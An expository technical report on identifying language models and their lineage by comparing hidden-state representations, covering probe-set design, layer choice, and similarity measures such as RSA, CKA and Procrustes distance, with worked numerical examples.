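# Identifying Language Models by Comparing Their Internal Representations

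## What it means to identify a language model from its representations

A language model is a neural network that reads text and assigns a probability to every possible next piece of it. Many published models are built from someone else's model. *TokenPrint* (Wu, Zhao and Chen, 2026) points out that a model card, the description released with a model, may omit the checkpoint (the exact saved set of weights) that the makers started from. Identifying a model means using evidence in the model itself to work out which one it is or where it came from.

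An examiner can look for that evidence in the model's internal activity. The examiner gives two models the same inputs, records the numbers each one computes while producing its answer, and compares them. The size and shape of the difference can indicate whether the two models are the same, related or unrelated.

### Layers, hidden states and representations

Text enters a model as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Xu, Yue and colleagues (2025), in *Copyright Protection for Large Language Models*, describe the path from there. The model turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer mixes in information from the earlier tokens and puts out a new vector for every token. That vector is the hidden state. After the last layer the model multiplies the hidden state *h* by a table of weights *W*, adds a further set of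 learned numbers *b*, and applies a function called softmax, which turns the resulting scores into probabilities that add up to 1:

p(next token) = Softmax(*Wh* + *b*)

A representation is the vector that a given layer of a model computes for a given input. Meta's Llama-2-7B, for example, has 32 layers and hidden states of 4,096 numbers, according to *Training Leaves Traces* (2026), so a ten-token prompt produces ten vectors of 4,096 numbers at each layer. If an examiner keeps one vector per prompt, *N* prompts give a table with *N* rows and one column for each number in the hidden state. The examiner can then compare two models by comparing their tables.

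It is better to compare the relations between rows than to subtract one table from the other. Subtraction would be useless because column 17 in one model has nothing to do with column 17 in another, and the tables may have different widths. Relations between rows can be compared across models. For example, if one model places a sentence about a cat near a sentence about a dog and far from a line of Python, we can check whether the other model does the same. Representational dissimilarity is a score for how differently two models arrange the same inputs.

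### Why models that do the same task differ inside

Training usually begins from random weights, and the training objective doesn't determine which neuron takes on which function. *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* (Theus, Cabodi and colleagues, 2025) catalogues changes to a transformer, the standard architecture for language models, that leave its outputs unchanged. For instance, one can reorder the neurons within a layer if one reorders their incoming and outgoing weights to match. After some rewriting of the model's normalization steps, one can also rotate the space of hidden states by applying the matching rotation to every weight matrix that reads from or writes to that space. The individual numbers in a hidden state therefore depend largely on an arbitrary choice of coordinates.

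Shuffling or rotating a set of vectors doesn't change the distance between any pair of them, so comparisons of models rely on distances between inputs.

Unfortunately, other changes that preserve the output do alter the distances. Theiss, Saxe and colleagues (2026), in *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks*, work this out for networks with a single hidden layer. Write *v*ⱼ for the activity of neuron *j* across all the inputs. The table of inner products between inputs, from which the distances follow, is then a sum with one term per neuron:

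*H*ᵀ*H* = Σⱼ *v*ⱼ*v*ⱼᵀ

A neuron whose outgoing weight is zero contributes nothing to the output but adds a term to the sum. Rescaling can also change the sum. The common ReLU activation passes positive values through and sets negative ones to zero, so multiplying a neuron's incoming weights by a positive number α and dividing its outgoing weight by α leaves the output unchanged but multiplies that neuron's term by α². Theiss and colleagues prove that a broad class of output-preserving changes reduces to adding, duplicating and rescaling features in this way. Their worked example is XOR, a toy task in which the network must detect whether exactly one of two inputs is on. Networks computing exactly the same function could have nearly uncorrelated inner-product tables, and networks computing different functions could have highly correlated ones. Braun, Grant and Saxe (2026), in *Not all solutions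 are created equal*, establish both possibilities for two-layer linear networks.

These results concern small networks, and they show what is possible rather than what training tends to produce. Both papers also find conditions that remove much of this freedom. Theiss and colleagues recover a unique geometry, under certain conditions, by selecting the smallest weights that perform the task, and Braun and colleagues find far less flexibility in networks that must tolerate noise in their weights.

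How much of the freedom real language models use is an empirical question, and the evidence is mixed. In *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024) took five GPT-2 models that differed only in their random starting point and searched, over 100 million tokens of text, for each neuron's best match in the other models. Only 1–5% of neurons had a counterpart that consistently fired on the same inputs, including 1,253 of 98,304 in the medium-sized model. Yet after applying the permitted shuffles and rotations, Theus and colleagues could join independently trained GPT-2 models by a straight path of low loss, meaning that blends of the two sets of weights worked nearly as well as the originals. The models look much more alike after alignment than when compared neuron by neuron, and identification has to rely on whatever differences remain after alignment.

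If two models behave differently, their representations must differ at some layer, unless the final output step accounts for the whole difference. But two models that behave alike may still have dissimilar representations, as *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (2023) explains, so hidden states can distinguish models that their answers alone would not.

### Three questions about two models

In January 2024 an anonymous user uploaded a large model called Miqu-70B to Hugging Face, a site for sharing models. According to Xu and colleagues, Arthur Mensch, chief executive of the French company Mistral, later confirmed that it was an internal Mistral model that an employee of a partner firm had made public. People can ask three different questions about such a file, and the questions are easily confused.

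Anyone with both sets of weights can check whether a model is the same checkpoint as a known model by comparing the files. This is harder when the model is behind an API, a remote service that returns only outputs. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, compared text samples from commercial services offering Llama models with samples from Meta's released weights, and found that 11 of 31 endpoints served a different distribution of outputs. Finding a difference does not identify the cause. The provider may have fine-tuned the model (trained it further), quantized it (stored its weights at lower precision) or added a watermark.

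A verdict of "same checkpoint" means only that the test found no difference beyond its tolerance, and tests vary greatly in how small a difference they can detect. The method in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin et al., 2026) can detect a single step of fine-tuning from the probabilities a service reports. But a sensitive test can also flag legitimate differences, because honest providers do not all run a model the same way. Serving software can change the outputs of fixed weights, so *API-TAIL* (2026) calibrates its test against a range of legitimate configurations instead of a single reference. *AgentProv* (2026) describes a similar problem with text-based tests, where a provider's hidden instructions to the model can change its wording enough to cause a false accusation of substitution.

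**Is it derived from a known model?** This question is about the model's history, so the answer can still be yes after the answer to the first question has become no. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) lists the ways this can happen: one model may be a fine-tune of another, it may be assembled from pruned parts of another, or both may be separate fine-tunes of a common ancestor. The paper's tests on weights confirmed that Miqu-70B derives from Meta's Llama 2-70B, so the leaked file was both Mistral's model and a descendant of Meta's.

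A high similarity score does not show which of two models was derived from the other. The distance from model A to model B usually equals the distance from B to A, and two models derived from the same parent can be as close to each other as a parent and its child. Release dates or training records are needed to establish the direction. In *Beyond QA Matching*, Zeng, Chen and Wu (2026) present a method that ranks candidate parents for a suspect model, and they warn against treating its score as standalone proof of lineage or legal ownership.

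**Was it trained independently?** This question differs from the second in which answer has to be proved. Zhu and colleagues assume independence by default and compute a p-value, the probability of seeing at least this much resemblance if the two models had started from separate random weights. A tiny p-value justifies rejecting independence, but a large one does not establish it, since a true descendant can also produce a large p-value if somebody rearranged its internals after training.

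The word "independent" also has a narrower meaning here than in ordinary speech. Zhu and colleagues call two models independent if they had separate random starts, even if they learned from identical data or one learned by imitating the other's outputs, a process called distillation. *Training Leaves Traces* likewise counts distilled students as unrelated to their teachers. A survey by Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), *Implicit Identity Technologies for LLMs*, instead groups distillation with fine-tuning and quantization as transformations after which a model's identity should remain verifiable. A finding of "not derived" is therefore ambiguous unless the examiner says which convention applies. From here on, this report uses "derived" only for models made by altering another model's weights, which excludes distilled models.

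Models trained independently can also have similar representations. Wu and colleagues compared the words that models' late hidden states favour on 250 fixed prompts. The average overlap was 0.48 between models with identical training data and no shared weights, and 0.39 between fine-tuned models and their documented bases. Each average covers only three pairs, so the ordering is uncertain, but the results are enough to show that similarity alone does not establish descent.

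### What the examiner can see

A fingerprint is a measured property of a model that its maker did not plant and that helps to recognise the model or its descendants. The fingerprints available depend on the type of access to the model. *Fingerprinting Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) makes the usual distinction between white-box access, which covers weights, architecture, internal states and gradients, and black-box access, which covers generated text and output probabilities.

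An examiner with the weights can compare the parameters directly. HuRef, for example, uses the weight matrices to compute quantities that stay the same when neurons change order. The examiner can also run the model and read its hidden states, which makes it possible to use representation fingerprints such as REEF, which compares two models' hidden states on the same inputs. Some examiners may have only partial access, such as a set of hidden states without the weights, which Liu and colleagues call grey-box access.

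Black-box methods can learn more from a model's output probabilities than from its text. Zeng and colleagues measure how small edits to a multiple-choice question change the probabilities a model assigns to the answer labels A, B, C and D. However, *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025), an earlier version of the work by Chauvin et al., reports that only 23% of accessible services expose output probabilities. For the rest, methods must rely on text. Gao and colleagues test whether samples of text come from the same distribution, while LLMmap sends a few chosen queries and infers the model version from the replies.

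More access to a model generally gives stronger evidence. *Reading Between the Lines* (2025) attributes the greater reliability of white-box fingerprints to the weights being stable, while text outputs vary between samples. But a method with less access can do better. Zeng and colleagues tried to identify the parent of each of 22 suspect models from up to 19 candidates. Their method, which uses option probabilities, ranked the documented parent first for all 22, while REEF, which uses hidden states, did so for 15. REEF's designers built it to test whether one model is derived from another, not to rank close relatives.

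A watermark, unlike a fingerprint, is a mark that someone deliberately plants in a model or its outputs, and checking for it usually takes a secret key. The owner has to add a watermark before release, whereas an examiner can take a fingerprint from a model even if its maker did nothing to prepare for it. However, Liu and colleagues note that fingerprint evidence is generally probabilistic and carries no cryptographic guarantee. Papers use these terms inconsistently. Xu and colleagues use "fingerprint" for both and call the planted kind "invasive", and a well-known technique named instructional fingerprinting is a watermark in the sense used here.

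### The starting hypothesis

Klabunde, Ben Amor and colleagues (2023) gave an early statement of the idea for large language models in *Towards Measuring Representational Similarity of Large Language Models*. They wanted to know how similar the many newly released models were internally, and one intended use was detecting illegal reuse. They studied 11 freely available base models of about 7 billion parameters: RedPajama, Bloom, Falcon, Galactica, GPT-J, Llama, MPT, OpenLlama, OPT, Pythia and StableLM Alpha. They gave each model the same commonsense puzzles and programming prompts, recorded the last-layer representation of each prompt's final token, and compared the models with several measures, all of which ignore rotation and overall scale.

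StableLM Alpha's representations were very different from the other models' on the commonsense puzzles, as were OpenLlama's and OPT's on code. Klabunde and colleagues concluded that representations "do not seem to be universal". This makes it harder to study one model and generalise to all of them, but it should help with detecting specific models.

This remains an expectation, because the study did not try to detect anything. For the programming prompts it did add two related code-trained models, CodeLlama and CodeLlama-Python, and only the Python version looked generally dissimilar to the other models. Identification requires related models to be reliably similar as well as unrelated models to differ, and one related pair is too few to show whether they are. The researchers also reported three difficulties. Their measures disagreed about which models were unusual, even though they ignored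 the same transformations. The results also depended on the task. By one measure, GPT-J looked ordinary on commonsense puzzles but dissimilar on code. Finally, some scores were hard to interpret because they had no clear upper limit, so equal values could mean that the models were all equally similar or all equally dissimilar.

Anyone who wants to turn the hypothesis into a judgement about two particular models has to take these steps, in this order:

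1. Decide which of the three questions is at issue, and establish what access is available.
2. Choose the inputs, the layer and the token position.
3. Run both models and measure the dissimilarity.
4. Test for descent against pairs of models whose relationship is already known.
5. Check whether shared data or ordinary resemblance could explain a match.
6. Compare the remaining candidates to name the exact model.
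7. Report the result with its error rates, the measure and the inputs behind it.

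## Choosing the inputs, layer and token position

An examiner who can read both models' hidden states must still choose which ones to compare, because a comparison uses only a tiny share of them. That choice can determine whether two unrelated models appear related.

### From prompts to matrices

The examiner first fixes a list of prompts, called the probe set. Each model processes each prompt once, without generating a reply. The examiner saves the vector at one chosen layer and token position for each prompt, then stacks these vectors into a matrix with one row per prompt. With 200 prompts, Llama-2-7B gives a matrix of 200 rows and 4,096 columns. Sheared-Llama-2.7B, a smaller model pruned from Llama-2-7B, gives 200 rows and 2,560 columns. The widths may differ, but each row must represent the same input in both matrices. Klabunde and colleagues point out two ways this match can fail for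 language models.

If the examiner records the activity of two models while they generate text, the models will soon be processing different texts, because each usually picks its next word at random from its own probabilities. Even a single model, run twice, would give two different matrices. Fixed prompts avoid this because the examiner records only the activity that the prompt itself produces.

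The other is the tokenizer, which cuts text into tokens. Tokenizers from different makers cut in different places. If one keeps "surgeon" whole and another splits it in two, the same sentence might have 14 vectors in one model and 15 in the other, and the vectors no longer pair up from that word onwards. If the examiner keeps only the last token's vector, each prompt contributes exactly one row, however the tokenizer cut it. Klabunde and colleagues argue that this vector also has a similar meaning across models, because at the last layer each model uses it to predict what comes next. Another reason to use it, given by Tang, Wu and colleagues (2026) in *From Representations to Computational Trajectories*, is that it can draw on the entire prompt in models that process text from left to right.

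An examiner can instead align the two tokenizations piece by piece, which allows finer comparisons but takes more computation. Another option is to average the vectors of all the tokens in a prompt, as *Scale, Drivers, and Limits of Representational Alignment Across Large Language Models* (Wu and Khosla, 2026) does. Averaging suits that study because half of its models are encoders such as BERT, in which every token's vector draws on the text to both sides and the last one has no special role. However, a threshold worked out for averaged vectors may not hold for last-token vectors, or vice versa.

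The wording around each prompt also affects the representations. For the commonsense puzzles of the Winogrande benchmark, Klabunde and colleagues gave every model a sentence with a blank and two numbered options, and ended each prompt with the words "Answer: Option". Because the last word was always the same, any differences between rows had to come from the context before it. A different template would have recorded the representations at a different point. The researchers list their prompt format as a limitation, and note that earlier work had shown that prompts affect outputs but had not studied their effect on representations in detail. The issue is more pronounced for chat models, since their usual formatting adds markers after the user's text, and the last token may then be a marker.

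Numerical precision has a much smaller effect. Tang and colleagues shuffled the internal dimensions of two models in ways that leave the outputs mathematically unchanged. At 16-bit precision, a similarity score that should have stayed at exactly 1 fell to 0.9998 or 0.9999.

### How far the data changes the answer

Klabunde and colleagues scored every pair of their models for similarity on Winogrande and again on the programming prompts of HumanEval. The average correlation between the two sets of scores was only 0.34. The similarity of two models therefore depends on the input text, and a ranking of the most similar models on one kind of text is a poor guide to the ranking on another. Some of the difference is unsurprising, since the models were trained on different amounts of code.

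Ciernik and colleagues (2024), in *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets*, ran a much larger check of this kind on vision models. They scored every pair among 64 models on each of 23 image datasets, using centered kernel alignment (CKA), which usually runs from 0 to 1. The correlation between the scores from two datasets averaged 0.756. The pairs of models largely kept their order from one dataset to another, but their scores often changed. Scores varied most for pairs with a middling average similarity and little for pairs with a very high or very low one.

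If language models behave the same way, a near-copy should score close to 1 on almost any data, while the scores of unrelated models could vary widely between datasets. It is less clear whether the ordering would be as consistent as it was for images. The most consistent vision models were self-supervised, meaning that they learned from unlabelled data. Language models also learn this way, which is weak evidence that their ordering would be consistent too, but the 0.34 is evidence against it. The two figures are hard to compare, because Klabunde and colleagues had only 11 models in common between the two tasks, averaged over several measures, and switched between very different kinds of text, everyday sentences and code. Ciernik and colleagues also found that unusual data, such as medical scans and pictures of aircraft, gave patterns that matched those from almost no other dataset.

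Identification depends on the gap in similarity between related and unrelated models, and the choice of prompts changes that gap. In *REEF*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2024) computed CKA between Llama-2-7B and ten other models, five derived from it and five unrelated. They took prompts from TruthfulQA (questions that invite common false beliefs), ConfAIde (privacy), PKU-SafeRLHF (safety), ToxiGen (toxic language) and SST2 (sentences labelled by sentiment). Derived models scored higher than unrelated ones on all five datasets, but they recommended TruthfulQA because the gap was about 0.8 there and only about 0.5 on ToxiGen.

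Zhang, Xu and Zheng (2025), in *SELF*, repeated the measurement with seven models unrelated to Llama-2-7B, using REEF's settings of 200 prompts per dataset and the 18th layer. The table gives the scores for four of these models. Its last column shows how many of the seven score at least 0.5, the threshold at which Tang and colleagues, following earlier papers, call two models related.

| Prompts | Mistral-7B | InternLM2.5 | Pythia-6.9B | OPT-6.7B | Unrelated models at 0.5 or above |
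|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | 0.1975 | 0.1942 | 0.2307 | 0.2437 | 0 of 7 |
| ConfAIde | 0.2340 | 0.2308 | 0.2723 | 0.2419 | 0 of 7 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 0.5099 | 0.4307 | 0.4844 | 0.4764 | 2 of 7 |
| ToxiGen | 0.5894 | 0.6067 | 0.6151 | 0.4716 | 6 of 7 |
| SST2 | 0.6772 | 0.6628 | 0.6783 | 0.5982 | 7 of 7 |

With a fixed threshold of 0.5, the false positive rate (the share of unrelated pairs wrongly flagged) goes from zero to 100% when the examiner changes only the prompts. Raising the threshold to 0.7 would clear all seven models on all five datasets, but it would also miss some real descendants. When Tang and colleagues applied REEF to six pruned versions of Llama-2-7B, five scored between 0.42 and 0.68.

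Zhang, Xu and Zheng conclude that the swings almost eliminate the margin for a decision. They were promoting a competing method that uses only weights and needs no prompts.

 

Their conclusion is stronger than the results justify. Unrelated models' scores fall within 0.05 of one another on TruthfulQA and within 0.09 on SST2. A score of 0.65 would be highly unusual for unrelated models on TruthfulQA but typical on SST2, while 0.99 would stand out on both. The examiner therefore has to set a separate threshold for each set of prompts by running unrelated models on those prompts.

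Baseline scores can differ widely between papers that name the same dataset. Tang and colleagues also used 200 TruthfulQA prompts, the last token and layer 18, on the base and instruction-tuned versions of seven model families. Their unrelated pairs averaged 0.718, against roughly 0.2 in the other two papers, and none scored below 0.5. CKA has a known bias when there are few prompts, but this explains only part of the difference, since the average was still 0.646 after they corrected for it. The rest may come from the models, which were different and mostly newer, or from the prompts, since "200 samples from TruthfulQA" could mean questions alone or questions with answers. Anyone using a baseline from a published table should therefore measure it again first.

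### Broad layout and close neighbours

Wu and Khosla's results suggest that unrelated models can score so high because they agree more on broad differences between sentences than on fine ones. Wu and Khosla compared 16 models on 10,000 sentences from each of two web collections, using representational similarity analysis (RSA), which correlates two models' tables of distances between inputs. Over all pairs of sentences, the correlation between models averaged about 0.53. It dropped to about 0.10 when they kept only pairs in which one sentence was among the other's 50 nearest in at least one of the two models. Widening the neighbourhood to 2,000 sentences raised it to about 0.31.

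So two models will tend to place a recipe far from a court report, but will match much less on which of two other recipes is nearer to the first. Correlations often shrink over a narrow range of values, which may account for some of the drop. But the method does not always make the local score lower than the overall score. Wu and Khosla constructed a toy example in which the local score was 1.00 and the overall score only 0.14. In a varied collection of text, nearly all pairs are far apart, so an ordinary score mostly reflects the broad layout that unrelated models share.

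Finely contrasted prompts might identify models better, but Wu and Khosla measured only agreement between models and did not try to identify them. Less agreement between unrelated models helps only if related models still agree, and fine-tuning could plausibly disturb small distances before large ones.

Sentences that seem similar to a human reader are also not necessarily similar inside a model. Wu and Khosla built groups of 50 sentences that shared one property and measured agreement within each group. Agreement across varied sentences, the baseline, was 0.48. It was 0.50 among sentences with the same meaning, 0.52 among those posing the same task, 0.46 among those sharing a discourse context, and 0.44 among those that differed only in the people or things named. Agreement was much lower, at 0.33, only among sentences with the same grammatical form but different content words. A probe set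 would therefore probably gain nothing from paraphrases, but it might gain from repeating one sentence structure.

Their other experiments give some hints about which contrasts to avoid. They compared one model's distances among original sentences with another model's distances between originals and altered versions. Adding or removing a negation cut the correlation from 0.43 to 0.18, while swapping who did what to whom hardly changed it. Unrelated models seem to represent negation in similar ways, so it may not help tell them apart. In a separate test, giving one model paraphrases lowered agreement only from 0.47 to 0.44, but scrambling the word order lowered it to 0.22. If an examiner accidentally feeds two models slightly different text, the effect on the comparison may therefore be small or large, depending on how the text differs.

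The best evidence for choosing inputs deliberately comes from vision research. *Controversial stimuli* (2019) proposed comparing models of human vision on images that the models classify differently, because images on which they agree cannot show which model is better. *Distinguishing representational geometries with controversial stimuli* (2022) extended the idea to distances between faces. Faces chosen to make the models disagree improved the accuracy of model recovery (identifying which model generated a set of data), especially when the data were noisy. *Perceived face similarity reflects inverse-generative and naturalistic discriminative objectives* (2026) compared six models at 16 layers each. Faces chosen to make the models disagree gave every layer a geometry clearly distinct from those of all the other models' layers, while randomly chosen faces did not.

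These studies used faces and tuned the inputs to a known list of candidates, but a suspect model may not be on the list. Letting an examiner search for inputs that produce a difference is also risky, because the same search can find inputs that produce a match.

### How many prompts

Zhang, Liu and colleagues varied the number of TruthfulQA prompts from 10 to 1,000 and found that most scores settled after 200 to 300. Derived models scored close to 1 at every size, while the scores of unrelated models fell to below 0.2 as prompts were added. Using too few prompts therefore makes unrelated models look related, which risks a false accusation.

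Tang and colleagues found a similar range for their fingerprint, which tracks how much each layer changes a vector. It fluctuated with 10 to 20 prompts, but with 100 to 200 it was close to its value at 1,000. Some other measures first rotate one model's vectors to fit the other's. Klabunde and colleagues warn that with fewer prompts than dimensions, this rotation can fit accidental patterns and overstate the similarity.

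A score that has stabilised as prompts of one kind are added can still be different on another kind of text. Zhang, Xu and Zheng used 200 prompts from every dataset, and Mistral-7B's score still differed by 0.48 between TruthfulQA and SST2. Once an examiner has a few hundred prompts of one kind, adding a second kind will usually be more useful than adding another thousand of the first.

### Which layer

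Published studies differ in which layer they use. Klabunde and colleagues used the last layer, reasoning that models with similar vectors there have little room to differ in their outputs. Wu and Khosla used the second-to-last layer. Zhang, Liu and colleagues compared all the layers of Llama-2-7B with those of other models and chose layer 18 of 32, where a derived model scored 0.9973 and an unrelated one scored 0.2223.

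Layer 18 does not appear to be the only layer that works. In a separate test, Zhang, Liu and colleagues trained simple classifiers to tell true answers from false ones using Llama-2-7B's hidden states, then applied them to other models' hidden states at the same layer. At layers 18, 24 and 30, the classifiers were right more than 70% of the time on models derived from Llama-2-7B and about half the time, no better than guessing, on unrelated models.

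Very early layers are a riskier choice. Wu and Khosla found that in the first layer, scrambled sentences aligned across models nearly as well as intact ones. This suggests that early vectors mostly reflect which words are present, so even unrelated models would look similar there when given the same words.

Models of different depths raise a further problem. Layer 18 is just over halfway through a 32-layer model but three-quarters of the way through a 24-layer one. Tang and colleagues match layers by relative depth instead. If the shallower model has *M* layers, they number its positions *k* = 0, 1, …, *M* − 1 and pair each one with this position in a model of *L* layers:

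*p*ₖ = round( *k*(*L* − 1) / (*M* − 1) )

Pairing layers by relative depth matches layer 12 of a 24-layer model with layer 16 of a 32-layer model, and layer 18 with layer 24. A fixed rule like this also keeps the examiner from reporting only the best-scoring pair. Two 32-layer models have 1,024 possible pairs of layers, and the best of them will score misleadingly high for almost any two models.

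### Rules for a probe set

The prompts should come from several different kinds of dataset, such as everyday questions, code and plain web text. Unrelated models with known histories should be given the same prompts, so that each dataset has its own baseline. If a suspect model's similarity score is well above the baseline on every dataset, the match is much harder to attribute to the choice of text.

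The examiner should fix the prompts, their formatting, the layer, the token position and the thresholds before running the suspect model. Otherwise it is too easy, even in good faith, to keep adjusting them until the expected answer appears. Zhang, Liu and colleagues picked TruthfulQA because it gave the widest gap. That is a reasonable way to design a method, but the choice then needs testing on models that were not used to make it.

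Wu and colleagues published their prompts, code and model fingerprints so that others could verify the results. Tang and colleagues keep their prompts private, because someone who knows them can train a model to look unrelated on them. In their tests, such training drove the similarity towards −1 on the prompts the trainer knew, but it stayed above 0.5 on the owner's private prompts. One compromise would be to deposit the prompts with a neutral party before the test and publish them afterwards, though the next case would then need a new set.

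The examiner should report the result for every dataset, including any that contradict the conclusion. Wu and colleagues advise reading a score together with its margin over other candidates and the evidence from each domain, and an average over datasets hides both. For Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B, the report should include the scores of 0.20 on TruthfulQA and 0.68 on SST2, each beside the scores of other unrelated models on the same prompts.

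## Measuring the dissimilarity

After running the same *n* prompts through two models, the examiner has two matrices with one row per prompt: *X*, with *d*₁ columns, and *Y*, with *d*₂ columns. A similarity measure turns them into a single number. Researchers have proposed more than two dozen such measures, and four of them cover most comparisons of language models: representational similarity analysis (RSA), centered kernel alignment (CKA), orthogonal Procrustes distance and nearest-neighbour overlap. These measures can give different answers about which models are alike, and CKA and Procrustes can give a near-perfect score to two sets of random numbers.

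### Changes that a measure should ignore

Reordering a layer's neurons or rotating its space can leave a model's outputs unchanged. A useful measure therefore has to be invariant to such changes, meaning that the score stays the same when either matrix undergoes them. *Similarity of Neural Network Models* lists the changes that researchers usually consider and describes how each affects the distances and angles between prompts.

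| Change to the matrix | Distances between prompts | Angles between prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Reordering the columns | Unchanged | Unchanged |
| Rotating or reflecting the space | Unchanged | Unchanged |
| Multiplying every entry by the same positive number | Multiplied by that number | Unchanged |
| Adding the same vector to every row | Unchanged | Changed |
| Applying any invertible linear map | Changed | Changed |

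Reordering is a special case of rotating and reflecting, so a measure unaffected by all rotations and reflections is also unaffected by reordering. Invertible linear maps are the broadest group in the table. They include rotations and uniform scaling, and can also stretch one dimension more than another.

A measure cannot distinguish two representations that differ only by a change to which it is invariant. If it has too few invariances, a model looks different from a copy of itself with its neurons reordered, and if it has too many, unrelated models look alike.

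A measure should not ignore every invertible linear map when the matrices have more columns than rows, even though the next layer of the network could undo such a map. According to the survey, a suitable linear map can then turn almost any set of rows into almost any other. With 200 prompts and 4,096 dimensions, such a measure would therefore treat nearly every pair of models as identical. This rules out the plain form of canonical correlation analysis, an older technique that looks for the best-correlated combinations of columns, unless the examiner uses far more prompts or first reduces the number of columns.

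Klabunde and colleagues compared 7-billion-parameter models using measures that all ignore rotation, reflection and uniform scaling. They were less sure about ignoring an added constant vector, because it can change a model's final output, so they ran the comparison both ways and got similar results.

### Representational similarity analysis

To compare two models with RSA, the examiner first computes the distance between every pair of rows for each model and puts the results in an *n* × *n* dissimilarity matrix. The matrix is symmetric with zeros on its diagonal, so the examiner needs only the *n*(*n* − 1)/2 distances on one side of the diagonal, or 19,900 for 200 prompts. The examiner then correlates the two models' lists of distances, usually with Spearman's correlation, which replaces each distance with its rank.

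Both lists have the same length however wide the models are, so RSA can compare a model with 2,560 dimensions to one with 4,096.

This example uses four prompts and the six pairwise distances between them, with invented values. Model B derives from model A, and model C is unrelated to both.

| Prompts | A | B | C | Rank in A | Rank in B | Rank in C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
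| 1 and 3 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 4 | 3 | 5 |
| 1 and 4 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 5 | 6 | 3 |
| 2 and 3 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 3 | 4 | 1 |
| 2 and 4 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 6 | 5 | 6 |
| 3 and 4 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 2 | 1 | 4 |

When there are no ties, Spearman's correlation for *m* distances is

ρ = 1 − 6 Σ(difference in rank)² / (*m*(*m*² − 1))

With six distances, the denominator is 6 × 35 = 210. Every rank differs by one between A and B, so the squared differences add up to 6 and the correlation is 1 − 36/210 = 0.83. Between A and C, the squared differences add up to 14, so the correlation is 1 − 84/210 = 0.60.

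The derived model scores higher, but the unrelated one also scores well above zero. In both A and C, prompts 1 and 2 are close together and prompts 2 and 4 are furthest apart. Agreement on a few easy pairs like these is enough to produce a fairly high correlation, so a value of 0.60 is hard to interpret without a baseline from unrelated models.

The invariances of RSA depend on how the examiner measures distance. Euclidean distance is unchanged by rotation, reflection and the addition of a constant vector. Because Spearman's correlation uses only ranks, the score is also unchanged by uniform scaling. Cosine distance depends on the angle between two vectors, so rotation and scaling don't affect it, but adding a constant vector can. Another popular choice, one minus the Pearson correlation between two vectors, is unchanged by reordering the dimensions but not by rotation in general, because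 it subtracts each vector's own average across dimensions, which a rotation can change.

### Centered kernel alignment

CKA also compares two *n*-by-*n* tables, but they hold inner products instead of distances. The inner product of two vectors is the sum of the products of their matching coordinates. It is large when both vectors are long and point the same way. The tables are *K* = *XX*ᵀ for one model and *L* = *YY*ᵀ for the other.

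The next step is to centre the tables, which has the same effect as subtracting the average row from every row of *X* and of *Y*. In matrix form, this means multiplying by *H* = *I* − (1/*n*)**11**ᵀ, where *I* is the identity matrix and **1** is a column of *n* ones. The Hilbert-Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC), a statistic for testing whether two sets of measurements are related, then summarises how well the tables match:

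HSIC(*K*, *L*) = tr(*KHLH*) / (*n* − 1)²

The trace, tr, is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. In this formula it comes to the same thing as multiplying each entry of the centred *K* by the matching entry of the centred *L* and adding everything up. Linear CKA divides the result by what each table scores against itself:

CKA(*K*, *L*) = HSIC(*K*, *L*) / √( HSIC(*K*, *K*) × HSIC(*L*, *L*) )

The CKA score runs from 0 to 1 and equals 1 when the centred tables are identical up to an overall factor. Inner products stay the same when the dimensions change order, rotate or reflect. Centring removes any constant vector, and the division removes uniform scaling. As with RSA, the two models can have different widths. Tang and colleagues say that REEF and several other fingerprinting methods use CKA because of these properties.

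CKA uses the sizes of the entries, while RSA with Spearman's correlation uses only their order. A few prompts with unusually long vectors can therefore dominate a CKA score but have much less influence on RSA. CKA also includes the diagonal, which RSA leaves out. Including it is a serious problem when there are few prompts.

### Orthogonal Procrustes distance

The Procrustes approach tries to lay one model's representation on top of the other's. The examiner centres both matrices and scales each to unit size, finds the rotation or reflection *Q* that brings *X* as close as possible to *Y*, and measures what is left over:

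*d*(*X*, *Y*) = min over *Q* of ‖*XQ* − *Y*‖

The double bars stand for the square root of the sum of all squared entries. The singular value decomposition, a standard matrix factorisation, gives the best *Q* directly. The dissimilarity is a distance, so 0 means a perfect fit.

Because the method allows any rotation or reflection, reordering the columns doesn't affect the result. Scaling and added constants don't affect it either, but only because the preparation step removes them. The subtraction also requires matrices of equal width, so Klabunde and colleagues add columns of zeros to the narrower one, which changes neither distances nor angles.

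The drawback is that Procrustes distance can overfit when dimensions outnumber prompts, as Klabunde and colleagues warned. In a space with thousands of dimensions, 200 random vectors are almost perpendicular to one another and almost equally long. Any such set can be rotated nearly onto any other, much as the corner of one box can be turned to fit the corner of another. A small Procrustes distance between two models with 4,096 dimensions, measured on 200 prompts, may therefore be weak evidence that the models are similar.

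### Nearest-neighbour overlap

The fourth measure ignores most of the geometry and looks only at which prompts are close together. For each prompt *i*, the examiner finds the *k* nearest other prompts in each model, counts how many appear on both lists, divides by *k*, and averages over all the prompts:

overlap(*X*, *Y*) = (1/*n*) Σᵢ |*N*ₓ(*i*) ∩ *N*ᵧ(*i*)| / *k*

*N*ₓ(*i*) and *N*ᵧ(*i*) are the two lists of neighbours for prompt *i*. If *k* is 10 and the lists share seven prompts, prompt *i* contributes 0.7. The score is unaffected by any change that preserves the neighbours, including rotation, reflection, uniform scaling and a good deal of uneven stretching. It can also compare representations of different widths.

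In the four-prompt example, with *k* = 1, models A and B agree on every prompt's nearest neighbour. In both models, prompts 1 and 2 are nearest to each other, and so are 3 and 4, so the overlap is 1.00. Models A and C agree only for prompt 1, so their overlap is 0.25, even though their RSA score is 0.60. Chance alone would give 0.33, because each prompt has three possible neighbours. The example is far too small to prove anything about real models, but it shows how two models can agree on the broad arrangement of the prompts and disagree on most of the nearest neighbours.

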